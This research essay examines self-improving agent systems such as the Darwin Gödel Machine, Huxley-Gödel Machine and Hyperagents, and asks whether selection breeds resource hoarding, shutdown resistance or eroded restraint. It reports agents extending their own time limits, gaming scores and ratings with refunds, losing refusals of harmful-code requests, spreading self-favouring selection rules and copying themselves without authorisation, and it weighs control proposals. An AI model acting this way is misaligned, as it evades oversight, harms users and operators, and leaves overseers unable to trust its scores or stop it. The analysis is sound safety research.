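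In practice, a difference of only three solved tasks out of 60 would often not affect which agents are selected. Selection would reliably favour a habit that uses a lot of resources only if the habit raised the score by more than that, or raised it in many agents.

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine gains nothing by being harder to switch off, because the archive never removes a working agent. An agent that hasn't run for 70 iterations can still become a parent, whereas a program in Tierra or Core War has to avoid destruction to keep competing. A change that made an agent resist shutdown could spread by accident if a useful edit appeared in the same lineage, but selection wouldn't favour the resistance itself.

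The time limit is a possible exception. Zhang and colleagues stop every agent when its time runs out, so an agent that got around the limit could work longer and might score higher. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that automates machine-learning research, sometimes tried to extend its time limit when its experiments ran too long, instead of making them faster. A similar change could help a Darwin Gödel Machine agent reproduce, if it had access to the code that enforces the limit.

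### Whether expensive agents are acquisitive

Zhang and colleagues report that the Darwin Gödel Machine's better agents cost more to run than the first one, but that cost and performance are not strictly correlated, and some expensive agents do worse than cheaper ones. This is roughly what we would expect from the formula, which lets costs rise but doesn't directly reward them.

Mostly, this doesn't count as an acquisitive disposition, since the extra computing time goes into the task and the agent keeps nothing afterwards.

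A harder case is an agent that writes three fixes for every bug, even when the first plainly works. It uses more computing time than it needs, but this still looks more like waste than acquisition, because the agent ends up with nothing it can use later.

But the experimental setup explains this as much as the agent does. Suppose operators let agents carry unused machine time from one task to the next. An agent that always claimed the maximum could then build up a reserve, which might help it solve a difficult bug later. Selection on test scores would favour the habit even though nobody wanted agents to stockpile machine time. If the agent kept claiming the maximum on unrelated tasks where the reserve was useless, it would have a disposition to acquire resources.

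A scoring rule that seems harmless in a sandbox could reward gaining resources elsewhere. This depends mainly on whether resources last beyond the task, whether having more of them raises later scores, and whether anyone charges for them. In the published runs, a strict time limit caps the resources an agent can use, and nothing suggests that it can save any for later.

### Losing restraint that nobody selects for

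Selection may also make agents more likely to seek resources without rewarding them for it. Language models learn some restraint in training. If the score doesn't measure restraint, a change that weakens that restraint can survive as long as it doesn't lower the score.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this kind of loss, although it concerns harmful requests rather than resources. The paper uses "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to harmful results nobody intended. In one experiment, the researchers used AFlow to search for a workflow that was good at programming exercises. The original workflow refused 36.3% of requests to write harmful code, but the workflow evolved over 20 rounds refused only 5.6%.

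The evolved workflow, which seemed safe, wrote three answers and picked the best. Shao and colleagues found that the last step tended to favor detailed answers, so when the request was for malicious software, it could pick a working version over a harmless imitation. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent also writes several candidates and chooses between them, so it might have a similar weakness, which its coding scores wouldn't reveal.

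The largest fall in refusals came from an agent that, over three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, wrote down strategies that had helped it fix bugs. When it was given these notes, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat the notes only as references raised the rate to 66.9%. This shows that experience can weaken an agent's restraint, but it doesn't show that selection can, because the experiment didn't choose between competing agents. The AFlow result is closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine because AFlow chooses between workflows by their scores.

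Shao and colleagues also gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. An agent might create a tool in the first task and could reuse it in the second, where security mattered. Averaged over eight models, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This rate is worrying for anyone who uses such agents, but we can learn little about drift from it because there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

In one of their cases, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. It was pursuing its score by giving away the company's money, so an agent can drift away from what people want without trying to acquire more resources.

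If restraint declines when the score ignores it, including restraint in the score should help. Rosser and Foerster (2025) tested this idea in *AgentBreeder*, which evolves scaffolds for groups of agents. Selecting for both safety and ability made the scaffolds safer, while selecting for ability and against safety produced capable scaffolds that were easier to misuse. This is good evidence that the selection rule can raise or lower safety, at least as benchmarks measure it.

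Robeyns and colleagues similarly suggest testing each new agent for safety before letting it modify the next one. These tests could check whether an agent shows restraint with resources, provided the agents can't edit the record of what they use.

### How to test the effect of selection

Each of these studies lacks something. Tierra has no agents, the food simulation has no inherited differences, and the Darwin Gödel Machine gives its agents almost nothing to acquire. A better experiment would start every population with the same agent and the same frozen model, and vary only how agents become parents:

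| How agents become parents | What the group would show |
|---|---|
| At random | What the edits do without selection |
| By test score, with free computing time | The effect of the Darwin Gödel Machine's kind of rule |
| By test score, minus a charge for computing time | Whether charging prevents waste from becoming a habit |
| By earning computing time on tasks and spending it on copies of themselves | The effect of competition for resources and survival |

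In the last group, an agent that ran out of computing time would disappear. Researchers would still design this world, as Ray designed Tierra, but they wouldn't choose the parents. They would have to keep it in a strict sandbox, for the same reason Ray ran his programs only on a simulated computer. He worried that programs evolving on real machines could become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

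After the breeding, the researchers would give the first agent and the final agents from every group the same new tasks. Extra resources would be available but wouldn't help with any of the tasks. The researchers would count how often each agent took more resources than it used or interfered with a scheduled shutdown. The instructions shouldn't mention death, hunger or rivals, since those words could prompt the model to act out a survival story.

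If the final agents in every group took no more resources than the first agent, selection would probably not be the source of any tendency they had to take them. If only the last group took more, Boudry's distinction between breeding and blind selection would look right. It would be worse for the optimists if the group selected only on test scores took more than the group with random parents, because ordinary breeding for performance would then be enough to increase the tendency. Defenders of instrumental convergence might expect agents that became better at planning to take more whichever group they came from, but the results could support that only if the tasks gave agents lasting goals.

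The experiment needn't be very expensive. Testing each agent on Polyglot costs about $5, so a run of 80 agents would cost about $400. Ten runs for each of the four groups would cost about $16,000, plus the cost of writing the edits and running the final tests. Repeating the runs matters more than adding final tasks, because testing the descendants of one lucky mutation on a thousand tasks still gives evidence about only one lineage.

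A positive result would be easier to interpret than a negative one. Boudry expects selfish drives to need thousands of generations, and 80 edits may be too few to produce them even if he is wrong about the exact number. Tierra ran thousands of generations in hours because its programs were tiny. Researchers could get closer to that speed by using small, cheap models and tasks that take seconds. They could then check whether any tendency that evolved also appeared when they ran the same scaffolds with a stronger model.

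## Whether people keep control of the selection rule

Boudry's argument that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents are domesticated depends on people writing the rule that picks the parents, and no agent in that system can change that rule. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also uses a human-written rule but scores agents by how their descendants perform. Hyperagents, another later system, lets agents rewrite the procedure that produces their successors and, in one trial, the rule for choosing parents too.

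### Judging agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that a good programmer also produces good successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that this assumption is often wrong. A high scorer's descendants may never improve, while a weaker agent's descendants may end up scoring much higher. They prefer to judge an agent by its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

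Their measure, clade metaproductivity, is the score to expect from the best agent in the clade when the run ends:

$$\text{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T},a)=E_{\mathcal{T}_B\sim p_\pi(\cdot\mid\mathcal{T},a)}\left[\max_{a'\in C(\mathcal{T}_B,a)}U(a')\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the family tree so far, $a$ is the agent in question, and $\pi$ is the rule the search uses to make choices. $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the finished tree, $C(\mathcal{T}_B,a)$ is the clade of $a$ within it, and $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ solves.

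Wang and colleagues prove that a system with the exact value of this number could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. These assumptions remove much of what made the original hard to build. Nobody can know the number during a run, because it depends on agents that don't exist yet.

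The system therefore estimates it from the tests so far. It counts the tests that the agent and its descendants have passed and divides by the number they have taken:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a)=\frac{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)}{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)+n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)}$$

Suppose agents A and B have each taken 60 tests, and each has three working children that have also taken 60 tests apiece.

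| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Descendants' average score | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Weight in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| Tests passed in the clade, out of 240 | 93 | 123 |
| Estimated clade metaproductivity | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would be nearly twice as likely to pick A as B, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would almost always pick B. It uses Thompson sampling rather than taking the highest estimate, because an estimate based on a few tests could easily be wrong. Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each agent from a distribution around its estimate and picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide after few tests and narrow after many.

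With 240 tests behind each estimate, A would beat B in fewer than one draw in 100. If each agent had taken only 20 tests and its descendants another 20, the estimates would be 0.425 and 0.475, and A would win about a third of the time. Lines with few tests therefore still get picked sometimes. As the budget runs down, the system narrows the distributions, so it increasingly picks the lines with the highest estimates.

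The estimate is an average over the clade, but it is meant to predict the score of the clade's best agent. Wang and colleagues reduce this mismatch by giving more tests to agents that do well, so strong descendants count for more in the average. The system tests agents one task at a time and can drop an unpromising one early. It adds a new agent only when the existing ones have been tested enough, which gives roughly 55 agents for 800 tests.

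### How well the new rule works

Wang and colleagues used finished runs to test whether descendants are a better guide than scores. For each agent, they found the best score among its descendants and checked how well each system's measure would have predicted it. To avoid circularity, they left the branch containing that best descendant out of the clade estimate. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for the clade estimate and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores. On Polyglot, the figures were 0.63 and 0.38. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. With equal weights, the clade estimate's lead shrinks on SWE-bench, to 0.51 against 0.41, but grows on Polyglot.

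The final scores differ much less. Both machines started from the same agent and used 800 tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 40% to 56.7% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine and to 53.3% with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, it rose from 20.3% to 30.5% and 27.1%, respectively. The difference in processor time was larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 and 2,385. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine also starts a new edit or test whenever a processor is free, which would save time under any selection rule. The correlations are better evidence for the clade measure than either the scores or the hours.

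In a longer run of 8,000 tests, the system improved an agent built on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4% on the full SWE-bench Verified. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the improved agent scored 40.1%. This was well above the starting agent's 34.8% and about the same as the 39.6% scored by SWE-agent, a human-designed system using the same model.

### Whether this is biological fitness

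Clade metaproductivity resembles biological fitness in that both depend on an individual's descendants. A mule may be strong and healthy, but its fitness is low because it almost never has offspring. However, biological fitness measures how many descendants an organism leaves, while clade metaproductivity measures how well an agent's descendants do on tests that people chose, so an agent with one excellent child can outrank an agent with fifty mediocre ones.

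Dairy breeding is a closer parallel. Bulls give no milk, so breeders have long judged a bull by how much milk his daughters give. This practice didn't make bulls feral. People still decided what made a good daughter, just as Wang and colleagues choose the tests.

But the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule directly rewards skill at self-modification, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's, because it counts the successes of an agent's descendants towards the agent's own chance of reproducing. People are now deliberately breeding agents to produce good successors. This gives some support to Müller and colleagues' worry that agents are acquiring the skills they would need to reproduce without people.

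The rule can also reward benefits that appear a generation later. Suppose agents could leave unused machine time to their children. An agent that hoarded time it didn't need might score no better, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would not reward the hoarding. But if its children used the extra time to pass more tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour that agent. This example is hypothetical, since nothing suggests that agents in the published runs could leave machine time to their children.

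Wang and colleagues describe one evolved agent that modifies itself several times in response to a single instruction, and suggest viewing it as "self-motivated". The code they print doesn't support such a strong description. One function meant to resolve errors only writes messages that it would attempt to install a missing module or fix a line, then reports that it attempted a resolution. An agent also doesn't need a motive to repeat an edit several times.

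### Agents that rewrite how they make successors

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed routine prompts o1 to suggest what to change in the agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this works for coding because solving the tasks and modifying the agent are both programming. Evolving an agent to write better poetry wouldn't necessarily make it better at editing its own code. Their system therefore lets the meta agent edit itself as well as the agent that does the task.

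The version of November 2026 lists what a hyperagent can change, including its prompts, tools, memory, logs and error handling, as well as how often and in what order it calls the model. The hyperagent can't change the foundation model, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of iterations. In the main experiments it can't change the selection rule either. That rule is close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but it compares each agent with the average of the three best scores so far rather than with a fixed 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 loses most of its chance of selection once the top three average 0.8.

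Hyperagents weaken one safeguard of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which every edit began as a plan to improve coding ability. The first hyperagent's meta agent is told to modify any part of the codebase, and is given the location of past results and the number of iterations left. The instruction doesn't include a purpose, and later meta agents can rewrite it. The reported edits were still attempts to raise scores, but the system no longer guarantees this.

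On the full Polyglot benchmark, Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the earlier system's had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The other two tasks were further from programming. In one, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and in the other, they wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs on held-out tasks.

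| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Full Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the improvement, because the first agent scored nothing for answering in the wrong format. At one stage, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so the gain over guessing is closer to 20 points than 71. The lead over the hand-customised version is not statistically significant on either task. The results suggest that agents rewriting their own improvement procedure did at least roughly as well as agents whose procedure was tailored by people, which is still notable.

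### Improvements that carry over

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents in general. They took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robot rewards, froze the meta agents, and had them develop agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. After 50 iterations, the best graders agreed with human experts 63% of the time. The best graders developed by the original meta agent and by meta agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero. Transferring only the evolved meta agent to the new task gave 62%, while transferring only the agent that did the tasks gave 10%, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent.

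Formatting probably explains part of this gap too, because the first agent again failed to answer in the required format. When the search could also improve itself and ran for 200 iterations, it reached 61% starting from the original agent and 64% starting from an evolved hyperagent. The inherited skill seems to save time more than it raises the final score.

Some evolved meta agents had given themselves a memory that lasts across generations, though nobody had told them to. In one note, an agent identified the best earlier versions, attributed a recent drop to an over-correction, and set a target accuracy of 62–64% for the next attempt. A lineage that keeps such notes comes closer to having the lasting goal that instrumental convergence requires. But the goal in the notes is still a test score, and the lineage mostly accumulates advice on how to raise it.

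A meta agent could also make several variants within one iteration, test them and submit the best one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues mention that awareness of the remaining budget makes this possible. The official rule would then choose only among variants that the agents had already selected by their own rules. The agents would therefore do some of the selection without anyone unlocking a fixed part of the system.

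### Letting agents choose the parents

In a preliminary trial, agents could edit the selection rule itself. The search began by choosing parents at random, and at each iteration the newest agent in the archive picked the next parents using its own version of the rule. In all five runs, agents soon replaced random choice with something like

$$\text{score}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_i+1}}$$

where the score is adjusted to a common scale, $N$ is the total number of children in the archive, $n_i$ is the number this agent has, and $c$ sets the weight on exploration. Programmers know this approach as an upper confidence bound. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, it favours high scorers and agents with few children. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and recency, and some explored more widely when progress stalled.

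Agents that could edit the selection rule did not outperform those using the human-written one. Averaged over paper review and robot rewards, the best agents scored 0.428 when parents were always chosen at random, 0.491 when agents could edit the rule, and 0.532 with the human-written rule. The differences aren't statistically significant. So far there is no performance reason to let agents control selection, but with five runs per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

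Of these experiments, this trial comes closest to a case where the domestication argument fails. People still wrote the tests and could end the run, but the agents' own code determined which agents reproduced, so by Boudry and Friederich's criterion the agents resembled animals that choose their own mates inside a fenced field.

The design could also let self-favouring rules spread in a way that ordinary selection on scores doesn't. If an edit adds a bonus for the agent's own relatives, the newest agent with this edit picks a relative that shares it, perhaps itself, as the next parent. The child inherits the edit, becomes the newest agent and does the same. The family could take over the run without scoring any better than its rivals. Some genes spread in a similar way, by disabling sperm that don't carry them, even when this doesn't benefit the animal.

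Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't describe a rule that explicitly favours relatives, but the recency bonus probably favours them slightly, because the most recent agent always makes the choice. They say they have released the logs of all their experiments, so someone could check whether the newest agents chose members of their own lineage more often than random choice would. A lineage that took over by favouring its own members would have gained influence over reproduction for itself, which is closer to an acquisitive disposition than anything in the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs. However, this behaviour would be specific to one selection routine and might not appear in any other task.

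### The designers' limits and warnings

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, and that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. They count iterations rather than computation. An evolved agent may make more calls to the model than its ancestors, up to a time limit, so Hyperagents, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, allows the use of computation to increase.

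All the agents ran in sandboxes with limits on time, memory and computation. The designers hid the final test tasks from the agents, but acknowledge that this doesn't stop an agent from gaming the scores used during the search. They also warn that such systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that today's safeguards may become "strained or infeasible" as the systems grow more capable.

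Their plans are hard to reconcile with these warnings. They say they fixed the evaluator and the selection rule partly for safety and to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. Yet their directions for future work include opening up the search process, the evaluation, the execution environment and eventually the hardware. They say the safety questions must be worked out first, but don't say what would count as working them out.

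### Agents in company research

AI companies now use agents heavily to develop new AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had proposed its own measures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by those measures, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February,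 and about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It didn't work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. These agents help to build the next model, but unlike agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, they don't leave edited copies of themselves that reproduce according to test scores. People still decide what to train and release, but they would have much less control if they simply approved whichever candidate did best on tests that the agents had written.

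### Proposals for keeping control

"Darwin Gödel Machine" suggests using an evaluator that agents can't modify. "Hyperagents" has one, but an evaluator also needs evidence that agents can't alter, as agent 114's missing markers showed. In the trial of editable selection, the evaluator was fixed, but the agents decided how its scores affected which agents reproduced. To keep control, people would also have to prevent agents from changing how scores are used to choose parents.

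Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agent systems to keep lineage records that cover prompts, memories, tools, adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model), merged models, reward models and deployment settings. The research systems' archives already record some of this. Such records could help detect rare failures if evaluators pooled results across related agents, as Wang and colleagues pool test scores. A 60-task test of one agent would usually miss a fault that causes a disaster on one task in 1,000. Testing 20 related agents that all inherited the fault, on 60 independent tasks each, would reveal it about 70% of the time, provided the tests can detect the disaster.

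Müller and colleagues' proposal for central control of replication deals with a different danger, which the reports of unauthorised self-copying illustrate: that agents will start to reproduce outside any system people run. To decide when a system needs such controls, Rana and Singh would ask "Can this system become a lineage?", and they name five properties to assess. Applied to the two research systems, the assessment might look like this:

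| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Creating new copies | Only when the search asks for a child | Only when the search asks for a child |
| Passing changes on | Code, including prompts and tools | Also the meta agent and, in some lineages, memory |
| Producing variation | The parent follows o1's plan | The parent's meta agent decides what to change |
| Selection pressure | Coding scores and number of children | Scores on various tasks and number of children; in one trial, the agents' own rule |
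| Access to the outside world | Commands in a sandbox | Commands in a sandbox |

Both systems have inheritance, variation and selection, but they remain contained because they can't copy themselves independently or reach much of the outside world. Rana and Singh's suggested thresholds focus on these two barriers. An agent should not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers should be able to revoke each variant, keep an independent log of risky tool calls, and run shutdown tests specified in advance, including under unfamiliar conditions.

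The ban on acquiring cloud computing is the most useful of these against an acquisitive disposition, because it removes an opportunity to act on that disposition and is fairly easy to audit. The shutdown tests could catch resistance that a coding benchmark would miss. But Rana and Singh set no thresholds for the other properties. They don't say how much inherited memory is too much, or how strong selection has to be before a system needs closer control. Thresholds would be hard to choose, since a sandboxed experiment and a commercial service could use the same evolutionary loop but carry very different risks.

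Enforcement may be even harder, because the code for both the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents is public. Hyperagents sets in software what its agents can and can't edit, and anyone who downloads the code can change those limits or run the system without a sandbox. Records and release rules for large developers would do little to stop them.
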